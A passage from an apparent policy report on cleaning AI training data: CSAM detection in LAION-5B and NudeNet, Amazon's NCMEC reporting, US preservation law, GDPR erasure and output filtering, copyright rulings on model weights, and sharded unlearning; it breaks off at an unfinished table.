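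The neighbour search produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates to check with PhotoDNA. For images that PhotoDNA didn't match, the team used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, which can flag abuse images that aren't on any list. The classifier ran in a temporary cloud environment, and C3P received the highest-scoring results. Finally, the team compared the exact hashes already stored in LAION's table with a list from NCMEC. This was the crudest test, but it didn't require the images themselves, so it could also cover dead links.

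The search found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside bodies validated 1,008 of them. The other 2,218 were neither confirmed nor ruled out. The report called its count a significant undercount, partly because hash lists are incomplete and about 30% of the links the team checked were dead. A developer that had downloaded the images before those links died could still have had copies. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what the team found, and described this as a gut feeling.

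LAION, the German non-profit that built the dataset, had tried to filter out illegal material by having a model compare images with a set of keywords. Thiel told Hendrix that, with a child-safety organisation's help, LAION could have caught every known abuse image while assembling the dataset. "Every" is probably too strong, since hashes miss some images, but hash matching was available, cheap and much better than the filter LAION used.

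### From LAION-5B to Re-LAION-5B

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before the report appeared. LAION (2024) complained that it had heard of the findings only a day before publication, and from Bloomberg, whereas computer-security researchers normally warn the affected organisation first. Thiel confirmed to 404 Media that he hadn't contacted LAION beforehand. The complaint is fair, though LAION had known of the risk since at least 2021, when its lead engineer wrote in a public chat that there was "no guarantee" its filters had removed everything.

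The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024. To make it, LAION obtained about 14 million image hashes from C3P, 2.2 million from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, and a smaller set from Thiel. LAION already had exact hashes of the images in its table, which it had computed in early 2023 to stop anyone from slipping altered pictures into the dataset. It could therefore compare these with the hashes it received, without opening any suspicious links.

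C3P's list produced 1,129 matches, the IWF's 18 and Thiel's 1,714. The lists overlapped, and LAION removed 2,236 links in all, including the 1,008 that outside bodies had validated for Stanford.

LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links that could lead to CSAM known to its partners, since many of the links are probably dead. LAION also says this disproves claims that the dataset contained many thousands of such links, but the evidence doesn't support that conclusion. LAION used exact hashes, which miss resized copies of known images, and no hash matching can find unknown images. Thiel also supplied 3,114 hashes, so at least 1,400 of them matched nothing, and LAION doesn't explain why. The original dataset could easily have contained more illegal links than LAION removed.

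LAION's advice to other developers is more persuasive. LAION concluded that even the best current filters aren't reliable enough alone, and that anyone building a dataset from the web should get hash lists from organisations such as C3P and the IWF.

### Abuse images in a nudity detector's training data

Some developers filter their data with software that detects nudity, which has its own training data. One such training set, NudeNet, contains more than 700,000 images from social media, image-hosting services and pornography sites. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity, compared NudeNet with known abuse material and reviewed the results by hand. *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images that C3P knows or suspects to be abuse or exploitation material, or otherwise harmful images of minors. More than 120 of them show victims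 who have been identified or are known to C3P.

That is about one image in 1,000. In LAION-5B, going by the links that LAION removed, the rate was about one in 2.6 million. C3P counted a wider range of material, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it. The more likely reason is that NudeNet's makers deliberately collected sexual images, from sources where it is often hard to tell people's ages. C3P looked only for material it already knew of, so it would have missed any other abuse images.

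The NudeNet dataset had been available on Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data, since June 2019. C3P found more than 250 academic works that cited or used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of 50 that the charity examined, 13 had used the dataset and 29 had used the classifier or model. Because NudeNet contains pictures rather than links to them, anyone who downloaded the full set also downloaded the abuse images.

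A research group that tried to be careful by screening its data with this classifier was using a tool built with unscreened data. The classifier may still be good at detecting nudity.

### Amazon's million reports

In 2025 Amazon scanned billions of publicly available images and videos before training its models on them. It removed everything its software flagged and reported it all to NCMEC through an account called Amazon AI Services. That account filed 30,759 reports in 2024, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. In 2025 it filed about 1.1 million.

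NCMEC could do nothing with Amazon's reports. Fallon McNulty, who runs its CyberTipline reporting system, complained that Amazon had provided almost no information about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online (*Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, a Bloomberg investigation in The Star, 2026). Without a source, NCMEC can't get the material taken down, and the police can't look for the offender or the child. NCMEC told Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, that the reports didn't even include the file or its hash.

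Amazon explained that it had deliberately set an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, which produced many false positives. A spokesperson said that because of how Amazon obtained the data, it didn't have the details about its sources that an actionable report needs. According to NCMEC's account in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, an Amazon representative said that its systems were "intentionally designed not to collect or retain information" about the content or the user associated with it.

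In April 2026, Amazon (2026) answered questions from Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman, and disclosed that human reviewers had checked all 1,098,047 detections and confirmed 4,376 as CSAM. The other 99.6% were false positives, and Amazon retracted those reports.

Amazon's figures follow the same pattern as the worked example. In its transparency report for 2025, Amazon said it scanned "billions" of items. If that means at least 2 billion, its software wrongly flagged at most about one lawful item in 1,800, a lower false-positive rate than the 0.1% in the example. The software still produced 250 false alarms for each real abuse image. Amazon used hashes, which people tend to think of as the precise tool, but Pfefferkorn notes that false matches can happen when a company sets its matching standard low enough.

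Amazon used one threshold to decide both what to delete and what to report, and its reviewers looked at the results only afterwards. Its defence of that threshold is sound for deletion, because wrongly discarding a million items out of billions is a trivial loss, but it doesn't justify sending the same million items to an organisation that passes reports to the police.

The explanation about missing sources is even weaker. By April, Amazon had found web addresses for some of the confirmed images and given NCMEC those addresses, so it could have provided at least some of that information earlier. Its reviewers had also checked more than a million detections, so it had either kept the files or could fetch them again.

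According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, NCMEC told Grassley in August 2026 that Amazon now has people review detections from the public web before it reports them, and that its reports include source addresses, file names and the files.

Meanwhile, the reports had misled the public about how much AI-generated abuse imagery was being found. NCMEC's form had a single box marked "Generative AI", which Amazon ticked when it found abuse images in training data. In July 2025, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet, the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months. About 380,000 of those came from Amazon, and none of Amazon's reports concerned an AI-generated image. Pfefferkorn points out that even the press release for a Senate bill on CSAM in AI training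 data cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading.

Public reports don't make clear how much CSAM other developers are finding. NCMEC counted more than 12,000 reports in 2025 of CSAM that companies other than Amazon had identified in training data. But in January 2026 Bloomberg, citing an NCMEC official, reported that Amazon's peers had together made only "a handful". Nobody has publicly reconciled the two statements. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had found potential CSAM in their training data and reported it. Anthropic said it also searches its training data but hadn't reported any CSAM from it. Meta searches too but wouldn't say whether it had found any. These companies don't publish how much data they scanned or what threshold they used, so a low count could reflect clean data, a strict threshold or a less thorough search.

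### Keeping the evidence while deleting the data

US law required Amazon to report the apparent offences it knew about, but didn't require the reports to be useful. Under section 2258A, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§2258A Reporting Requirements of Providers*, a provider must report an apparent offence "as soon as reasonably possible" after it gains actual knowledge of the facts. It must give its contact details, but including anything else, such as the web address, the time or the image itself, is "at the sole discretion of the provider". The fines for failing to report don't apply to uninformative reports.

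"Provider" here means a company that offers online communication or computing services to others. That probably covers a large AI company with a public chatbot or a cloud business, but it may not cover a university group that assembles a dataset for its own research. Such a group would still commit a crime by knowingly keeping the files, so it has a strong reason to contact NCMEC or the police, but it would not have a provider's legal protections when doing so.

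A provider that submits a report must also preserve its contents for one year. U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) extended this period from 90 days. The provider must also preserve other files that are reasonably accessible and may give context about the reported material or person. It must store everything securely, limit staff access to what preservation requires, and follow the federal cybersecurity framework. It may keep the material for longer than a year to combat child exploitation.

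A developer that finds CSAM in its training set and simply erases it may be destroying evidence that the law requires it to keep. In practice, it has to move the files instead. Suppose a scan finds an abuse image in a training folder, and a reviewer confirms it on 3 March. The developer reports it that day and moves the file, its caption, its web address and the download record to an encrypted store that a few named employees can open. It then deletes the image from the training folder, from backups and from any smaller datasets made from the folder, and removes the address from its table of links. The developer has to keep the stored copy until 3 March the following year. It can train the model on the cleaned data during that time, although it still possesses the image.

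Possessing abuse imagery would normally be a crime. *18 U.S.C. § 2258B*, as published by Counsel Stack, protects providers and their employees from civil claims and criminal charges that arise from their duties to report and preserve it. The protection doesn't cover intentional misconduct, malice or recklessness. It is also unclear whether it covers a developer that takes preserved files out of storage for another purpose, such as testing whether its new classifier works.

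The duty to preserve the material ends after one year, but section 2258A sets no deadline for the provider to delete it. After that, the main reason to delete it is the general law on possession, unless the provider is keeping it longer for one of the permitted purposes.

Over-reporting makes this worse, because when software reports a lawful family photograph by mistake and the report includes the picture, the preservation duty applies to that picture too. If a company had Amazon's false-positive rate and attached every file to its reports, 249 of every 250 pictures it had to preserve would not be abuse imagery. Section 2258A doesn't address what happens to the duty if the provider retracts the report. Providers can avoid the problem by checking files before reporting them.

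The people who check datasets also need legal protection, which countries provide in different ways. The IWF has an agreement with prosecutors in England and Wales that lets it view and hold the material. Two researchers at Purdue University in Indiana have law-enforcement status and work in a secure police facility with surveillance cameras. The criminologist Bryce Westlake told 404 Media that he sends verification work to colleagues in Canada, where the law makes exceptions for research. A small developer has none of these arrangements, so its practical option is a hotline or a vendor such as Thorn. David Rust-Smith, a data scientist at Thorn, told Bloomberg that many more companies had asked for help cleaning datasets over the previous year.

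### Copies of a withdrawn dataset

When LAION withdrew LAION-5B, it asked everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. It couldn't force them to, and many copies were in circulation. Publishing a list of the links to remove would have created a directory of abuse images. Correcting the dataset silently was also risky because, as Thiel explained to Hendrix, the datasets were stored in systems that log every change, so deleting a few thousand rows would create a record of exactly which ones they were. Thiel had begun the project hoping to clean the dataset, but by the end he told 404 Media that LAION's datasets "kind of just need to be scratched".

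To avoid revealing which links led to CSAM, LAION removed far more entries than it needed to. The main version of Re-LAION-5B leaves out the 2,236 matched links, along with about 65 million entries that LAION's software rated as probably unsafe and whose text looked suspicious. Someone who holds the old table can compare it with the new one and delete every row that has disappeared. The comparison doesn't show which of the missing rows led to CSAM, since only about one in 29,000 was a matched link. This works well for holders who want to clean their copies, and it removes only about 1% of the dataset, but it has no effect on copies whose holders never hear of it or don't care.

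Other datasets can contain the same links. Hong and colleagues note that CommonPool draws on the same source as LAION-5B. A link that LAION removed in 2024 could therefore still be in CommonPool, unless CommonPool's curators ran their own search.

When a dataset is a table of links, having a picture taken off the website that hosts it breaks the link in every copy of the table at once. This is why the missing web addresses in Amazon's reports mattered so much. The Stanford team reported the addresses it found, and in December 2023 Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* stated that the source images were being removed. But takedown can be slow. LAION pointed out that about 1,000 links to well-known abuse images still worked more than a year after it had assembled the dataset.

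Copies of the pictures themselves are harder to delete. C3P sent a removal notice to Academic Torrents, and the abuse images in NudeNet are no longer available there, but anyone who downloaded the dataset between June 2019 and the removal may still have them. Contacting those people requires knowing who they are. Re-LAION-5B is better prepared because anyone who wants to download it must first state their affiliation. If another abuse image turns up in it, LAION can use those affiliations to start tracing the people who downloaded it.

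## Handling requests to erase personal data

A developer can search a training set for abuse imagery because child-protection organisations supply lists of what to look for. No such list exists for personal data, so erasing it usually starts with a request from one person. Suppose Élise Martin, a physiotherapist in Lyon, asks a chatbot about herself. It correctly answers that she has multiple sclerosis, which she once mentioned on a patients' forum, but falsely adds that a court convicted her of fraud. She asks the developer to erase both statements.

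The GDPR gives the developer one month to respond to an erasure request. The developer can take two more months if the request is complex or it has received many requests, provided it tells the requester about the extension.

### Finding where the answer came from

The most practical official guidance is *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), from CNIL, the French data protection authority. CNIL warns that personal data in a chatbot's answer may not come from the model, because many chatbots search the web or consult a database before they answer. If the chatbot found Élise's illness that way, the developer can block the page or delete the database entry without changing the model. If another company connected the database, she has to ask that company instead.

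The developer can check by switching off the search function and asking the model again. CNIL recommends a standing procedure for such tests, using carefully chosen prompts, and suggests asking people for the prompts that produced the answer. If the new answer also mentions the illness, the developer still cannot tell from it whether the model memorised the forum post or guessed. The fraud conviction probably never appeared on any page about her, so there may be no record to delete. CNIL nevertheless accepts that people may object to such inventions, for example a false claim that they committed a crime.

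The training set is easier to correct, provided the developer can find Élise in it. CNIL doesn't expect developers to keep names or faces just to answer later requests. If the developer can show that it can't identify Élise, it may tell her so. She can then send the address of the forum page or the username she used there. The developer may use those details only to handle her request, and it may ask for proof that the data are hers only if it has reasonable doubts.

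An index of scraped web addresses would make it much quicker to search a training set for a person's data. CNIL suggests keeping one but concludes that the GDPR doesn't require it. That is sensible up to a point, since forcing companies to store more identifying data could work against privacy. But it also makes it easier for a developer with poor records to answer that it found nothing.

### Deciding whether the right applies

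Developers that scrape the web usually rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that lets an organisation use personal data without consent unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh its own. Anyone whose data a developer uses on this basis can object under Article 21 of the GDPR, for reasons relating to their own situation. The developer must then stop unless it has compelling legitimate grounds to continue. If it has none, the person has the right to have the data erased under Article 17.

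Élise's second argument concerns her illness. Health is one of the GDPR's "special categories" of sensitive data, which organisations may not use without a specific exception. One exception covers information that a person has "manifestly" made public, and the developer will probably point to the forum. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, recalled in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that information can be publicly accessible without the person having manifestly made it public. A post under a username on a patient forum seems to be an example. CNIL specifically recognises a ground for erasure when people discover that a developer holds sensitive data about them without a valid exception.

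Besides freedom of expression and research, Article 17's exceptions to the right to erasure cover certain legal obligations and public-interest tasks, public health, legal claims, and archiving or statistics that erasure would seriously impair. For requests about the model itself, CNIL also weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm from disclosing it against the cost of the remedy. In one of its examples, a public figure asks a developer to erase them from a large language model that draws on many public sources, and the developer may in principle refuse because retraining costs so much. In the other, a person discovers that an insurance model reveals how much they received for a claim, and the developer must in principle offer a solution. Élise's case, which involves her illness, is closer to the insurance example.

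A developer can take steps before anyone complains that count in its favour when a regulator assesses its legitimate interest. The EDPB suggests leaving time between collecting data and training on it, so that people can object first. A developer could also offer an unconditional opt-out, or erase data on request even where Article 17 doesn't require it. But most people don't know that a developer has scraped their data, so a waiting period helps only those who find out.

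### Whether the weights contain her data

Once the developer has found the forum post in its training set, deleting it is simple. Whether Élise has any rights over the model depends on whether the weights contain personal data, and European regulators have disagreed about that.

The Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models don't store personal data. A language model splits text into tokens, which are usually fragments of words. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training adjusts numbers that represent how such fragments relate to one another. The model may encode that "ller" often follows "Mü", but the authority sees this as a fact about German, not about Mia Müller. It contrasts the fragments with vehicle identification numbers and IP addresses, which the EU's highest court has treated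 as personal data because they point to a particular person or their property.

Hamburg's data protection authority gave two responses to the fact that researchers had already extracted personal details from language models. First, a model can produce text that matches its training data by coincidence. Second, under EU case law, information is personal data only if somebody could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. Extraction takes expertise, and researchers have to compare the outputs with the original training data to confirm that it worked. One team spent only about $200 on queries, but the authority pointed out that the team also had to compare the results with nine terabytes of data.

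The EDPB took a different view in December 2024, five months after Hamburg. It found that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, its word for what happens when the weights retain information in mathematical form. Whether a particular model is anonymous therefore depends on the evidence. The developer must show that two risks are insignificant, taking account of all the means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use:

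- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, intentionally or not.

The anonymity test applies to every person in the training set, which makes it very demanding. If a training set covers 100 million people and the model has memorised retrievable details about one in a million of them, it would fail for 100 people. Regulators should also consider how the developer releases the model, what other information is available, how much an attack would cost, and whether outsiders could get direct access to the weights. A filter on the developer's website therefore does little to make an open-weight model anonymous. Some models, such as one tuned to imitate a particular person's voice, can't pass the test.

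The EDPB has the better argument. Hamburg's point about tokens would apply equally to an ordinary text file, which a computer stores as numbers that mean nothing individually. The test should be whether training data can be recovered from the weights as a whole, and some of it plainly can, since models have reproduced images and long passages of books. Hamburg's point about verification is also weak in a case like Élise's, because she can recognise her own diagnosis without access to the nine terabytes of training data. But Hamburg is right that a correct answer doesn't prove memorisation, and the weights may well contain no retrievable information about most people in a training set.

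CNIL follows the EDPB's approach and considers that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, especially about public figures. It is working with other French bodies on PANAME, which CNIL describes as a software library for assessing whether a model processes personal data. Courts face a related question in copyright law, which is whether a model's weights can contain a copy of a work.

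The disagreement has a limited effect on a chatbot's users, because HmbBfDI accepts that people can demand access, correction and erasure for a system's inputs and outputs. Élise could still have the developer deal with the chatbot's answers, but she could not demand anything about the weights. HmbBfDI also concludes that data protection law does not cover storing a language model on a server. On this view, if a company in Hamburg downloaded an open-weight model that had memorised her diagnosis, it would have no data protection duties to her until somebody ran the model.

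### If the training was unlawful

Suppose a regulator finds that the developer had no legal basis for using the patients' forum. According to the EDPB, the regulator can fine the company, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, it can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, if this is proportionate. The regulator may consider whether the developer could fix the problem in another way, such as retraining. The regulator can also order erasure even if Élise hasn't requested it.

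Whether a model trained unlawfully on personal data can lawfully be used later depends on who uses it and whether it still contains personal data. If it does and the same developer runs it, the regulator decides case by case, and the unlawful training counts against any claim of legitimate interest. If a hospital licenses that model, the hospital should have checked where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a violation. How thorough the check must be depends on the risk to the people in the training data.

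If a developer trained a model unlawfully but has since made it truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running the model, and the unlawful training doesn't make that use unlawful. The regulator can still punish the training. National law may be stricter, and the European Data Protection Board cites an Italian rule that bars the use of data processed in breach of data protection law.

Hamburg's data protection authority would treat every large language model as the EDPB treats an anonymous one, so it holds that unlawful training never makes it unlawful for another company to use the model. The two positions share much of their legal reasoning and differ mainly over whether a model contains personal data. The EDPB's approach does reward a company that trains a model unlawfully and anonymizes it afterwards, but the company has to prove that the model is anonymous and risks being ordered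 to delete it before it can do so.

### Retraining or filtering

If Élise's request succeeds, the developer can delete the forum post and retrain the model, or it can leave the weights unchanged and block the answer. CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy, but it is so slow and expensive that no company will retrain a leading model for one person within the three-month limit.

CNIL's solution is to handle requests in batches. The developer deletes the post now, adds a filter, and leaves the data out when it next trains a model. It should then give customers the new version and, if necessary, require them by contract to use it. This is a reasonable compromise for companies that train new models regularly. It has no effect on an old open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and it isn't available to a developer that has discarded its training data. (Machine unlearning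 might eventually provide a cheaper remedy, and CNIL warns that developers may have to grant tomorrow what they can refuse today.)

Complainants and developers disagree most about whether a filter alone is enough. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, complained to the Austrian regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI told him it couldn't correct the date. It could block answers that mentioned his name, but that would also have blocked other information about him. In March 2025 noyb complained to the Norwegian regulator on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of murdering two of his children. By then ChatGPT searched the web for information about people and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model and that hiding it was not the same as erasing it.

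CNIL agrees that a filter doesn't delete anything from the model, but accepts one if retraining would be disproportionate and the developer can show that the filter is effective and that users can't get round it. For a closed model, this gives Élise most of what she wants, since the chatbot stops revealing her illness to strangers. But her diagnosis could resurface if an update breaks the filter, somebody finds a phrasing that the filter misses, or the company publishes the weights.

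### Keeping a name in order to block it

A filter that blocks statements about Élise Martin has to recognise her name, so the developer must keep it. The developer may not have known that she was in its data before she complained, but afterwards it has her name on a list of people who asked for their data to be erased.

A name alone isn't enough for the filter to identify the right person. Martin is one of the most common surnames in France, so blocking every answer about anyone called Élise Martin would affect many other people. To block only answers about the right one, the developer might need to record that she is a physiotherapist in Lyon. To block only the harmful statement, it might also need to record that the statement concerns multiple sclerosis. Making the filter more precise therefore makes the developer's list more sensitive.

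The developer could store a hash of her name instead. The filter would hash each name in a draft answer and compare it with the list. This offers some protection against casual snooping, because employees who opened the list would see only meaningless strings. But anyone who obtained the list could hash every name in a telephone directory and look for matches.

Outsiders can also learn who is on a blacklist without seeing it. In late 2024, users found a few names that made ChatGPT stop mid-answer, and they soon began collecting them and guessing at the reasons. CNIL similarly warns that because a blacklist changes a model's outputs, it can make it easier to work out whose data was in the training set and who objected.

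For these reasons, CNIL prefers general rules to a blacklist. If a system isn't meant to provide personal data, its developer could use software to detect and replace names and other personal details in all outputs. A rule that blocks any statement about a private individual's health, for example, would need no record of Élise and would also protect people who never complained. But it would sometimes block legitimate answers, and the software would have to distinguish private individuals from public figures, which is often difficult. CNIL accepts a blacklist where general rules won't work, as long as the developer keeps it secure and assesses what it might reveal.

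Opt-outs before collection have the same problem. The EDPB suggests a list of people who don't want developers to collect their data from particular websites, and each person on it must supply information that identifies them on those websites.

### Sensitive data with a deletion date

Article 4a of the AI Act also allows a company to keep sensitive data for a protective purpose, but it requires the company to delete the data afterwards. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and wants to know whether the software gives disabled applicants lower scores. It can't easily find out without knowing which applicants are disabled. The official text, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, lets providers of high-risk systems use such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, on five conditions besides deletion:

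- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work.
- The company technically limits re-use of the data and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- It strictly controls and documents access, and only authorised people with confidentiality obligations have it.
- It does not send the data to other parties or let them access it.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

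The same article extends this permission to other AI systems and models, and to companies that use high-risk systems, if the bias is likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It doesn't oblige any of these companies to look for bias.

The deletion condition suits bias correction because the task can end. A developer tests the system, adjusts it, tests it again and deletes the records. A suppression list has no such end point, because the filter needs the name for as long as the model is in use. However, a corrected bias can return after a later update, and the company would then need to collect the data again to detect it.

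### The proposed change to the GDPR

Article 4a wouldn't help Élise's developer, which collected her diagnosis by accident. The European Commission proposed a rule for such accidents in November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. The Council of European Dentists reproduces the proposed text in a position document (CED, 2026). Developers would have to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data. If they still found some in a training set or a model, they would have to remove it unless removal required disproportionate effort.

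The EU member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), their version allows sensitive data in training data only if it is there incidentally. A company that finds such data must delete it or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep it out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

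This would settle part of the argument about filters, because the law would allow output suppression as a fallback for sensitive data in the weights. How often developers could use it would depend on the final wording. An exception for impossibility would be much narrower than one for excessive effort, because retraining a model without Élise's post is nearly always technically possible but nearly always disproportionate. A developer that publishes its weights would struggle to use the fallback, because third parties would then have whatever data the weights contain.

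The member states also want to write into the GDPR that companies may develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest. The group noyb calls this "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026), and argues that the company's interest would automatically prevail and that the safeguards in the text merely repeat existing duties. Cornelißen, however, expects that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. If Cornelißen is right, the change would mostly confirm what developers already do, though it would remove a legal doubt that complainants have been able to use. The text also keeps the right to object, whatever legal basis a company relies on.

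None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position and that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own in February 2027. The institutions would then negotiate. White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. The dispute over whether weights can contain personal data would therefore probably continue.

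### California's deletion laws

Since January 2025, the California Consumer Privacy Act has specified that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems capable of outputting it, so Hamburg's argument about tokens would be unlikely to succeed in California.

California's right to delete is narrower than Europe's. It covers information that a business collected from the consumer, and the Act excludes most information that is lawfully public. If Élise lived in California, she could ask the developer to delete what she had typed into its chatbot, and arguably any trace of it in the weights. She would have a much weaker claim over a forum post that the developer had scraped. The Act also explicitly allows a business to keep a suppression list, in the form of a confidential record of deletion requests, for purposes that include complying with the law.

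A second California law, the Delete Act, applies to data brokers, which are companies that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. Residents can use a state website to send a single deletion request to all registered brokers. Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to check for new requests at least every 45 days and delete the matching records. They must also disclose whether they have sold data to, or shared it with, a developer of generative AI in the past year. An AI developer is not a broker unless it sells such data, so the law mainly affects developers by reducing the supply of data they can buy. It does not require them to retrain models already trained on a broker's data.

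### When a court forbids deletion

A court can also stop a developer from deleting data that it is willing to delete. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted users' conversations as evidence of whether ChatGPT reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts, including paid ones, but not the version for large businesses.

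If Élise had asked ChatGPT about her illness that June and then deleted the conversation, it would have disappeared from her screen but remained on OpenAI's servers. European law only partly justified keeping it. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers duties under EU or member state law, so it doesn't cover an American court order to keep data. The exception for legal claims fits better, but it only lets a company keep what is necessary for the claim. Élise's questions about multiple sclerosis seem unnecessary for deciding whether OpenAI had copied newspaper articles.

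OpenAI objected to the order on privacy grounds, and the court lifted the general duty on 9 October 2025, effective 26 September. OpenAI could then delete new chats as usual again, except those from accounts the publishers had flagged. The logs it had already set aside under the order remained available for the lawsuit.

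## What to do with a model already trained on the material

A developer that has cleaned its training set still has the model it trained before the cleaning. It can filter the model's outputs without changing its weights, change the weights so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the material, train a new model without the material, or withdraw and destroy the old model. The costs rise steeply in that order. The stronger remedies usually provide better evidence about what is left in the weights, although regulators have sometimes ordered destruction without asking whether anything was left.

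### Filtering the output

A filter is the easiest remedy. A developer can add one within days, though it adds a little computing to every request and wrongly blocks some answers. If the prohibited outputs stop, the developer knows that the filter caught what its testers tried, but has learned nothing about what the weights retain.

For personal data, CNIL accepts a filter where retraining would be disproportionate. A German court has demanded more in a copyright case. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, found that ChatGPT would reproduce nine German song lyrics in response to simple requests. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, explains that the court treated the lyrics as physically fixed in the model because the model could reproduce them. The court rejected OpenAI's objection that ChatGPT only strings together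 likely words and doesn't always give the same answer. It didn't need to see the training data, because comparing the original lyrics with ChatGPT's answers was enough to convince it.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics both in its outputs and in the model itself, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. A filter keeps the lyrics out of the outputs but doesn't remove them from the model. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court recognised that developers can't easily remove training data from a finished model, but it still made that difficulty their responsibility.

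OpenAI could perhaps get around the order by keeping the same weights on servers outside Germany and filtering the answers it sends to German users, since the summary in *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* describes a ban on storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. In July 2026 the same court issued a broader ban against Suno, an American music generator, over six well-known compositions. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) reports that the court prohibited Suno from storing the works in its models and also from offering a model trained on them in Germany. A company that can't remove the works from its weights would in effect have to withdraw the model from the German market to comply with the second prohibition. Neither ruling is final, and OpenAI's appeal is pending before Munich's higher regional court.

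### The English ruling on Stable Diffusion

A week before the OpenAI judgment, the High Court in London seems to have reached the opposite conclusion. Getty Images, a picture library, argued that Stability AI had imported Stable Diffusion into the UK and that the model was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. The judge found that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*).

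The judge agreed with Getty that an infringing copy can be intangible, like a file in cloud storage, but ruled that it must contain the work at some point. In an earlier English case, a memory chip had held pirated data for a fraction of a second, and the court treated the chip as an infringing copy only while it held the data. The judge found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained Getty's pictures.

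The two courts had different evidence, so they disagree less than the headlines suggested. Smith (2025), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, recorded that Getty did not claim the weights contained its pictures, and that there was no evidence the model had memorised any of them. Getty argued that it didn't need such evidence, because making the weights would have infringed copyright if Stability had done the work in the UK. GEMA, by contrast, presented lyrics that ChatGPT had produced.

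An English court could still find that a model contains a copy of a particular work if a claimant proved that the model had memorised it. The repairs that Kowalczuk and colleagues tested on Stable Diffusion version 1.4 show that it had memorised some pictures. But Wilkins quotes the judge's description of the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training, and a developer would rely heavily on that description.

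Getty's appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026). Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* says a key question in the appeal is whether a model must store an actual copy to count as an infringing copy itself. The EU's highest court has a related case, brought by a Hungarian publisher against Google. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to that court has suggested Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot.

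None of these cases concerns abuse imagery, and a copyright ruling would not settle what a criminal statute means by possession. But a criminal case would raise the same factual question of whether a model's weights contain the material they can reproduce, and the Munich reasoning would help the prosecution. If weights that can reproduce a song contain it, it is hard to see why the same would not be true of a photograph.

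### Exact unlearning by sharding

Exact unlearning gives the same guarantee as retraining from scratch but takes less computation. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) describes the best-known method. The developer randomly splits the training set into, say, 20 shards and trains a separate sub-model on each. The system then combines the sub-models' outputs, for example by taking their most common answer.

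Each item is in only one shard, so 19 of the 20 sub-models were not trained on it. To delete a photograph, the developer removes it from its shard and retrains that one sub-model, which takes about a twentieth of the work of retraining everything. The developer can save more work by training each sub-model on its shard in slices and keeping a copy of the sub-model after each slice. If the photograph was in the eighth slice of ten, retraining can resume from the copy saved after the seventh. The developer also has to delete the later copies, because they were trained on the photograph.

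The saving shrinks quickly as deletions accumulate. A given shard escapes one random deletion with probability 19/20, and it escapes n of them with probability 0.95ⁿ. The expected share of shards that need retraining is therefore

1 − 0.95ⁿ

| Random deletions | Share of 20 shards touched |
|---|---|
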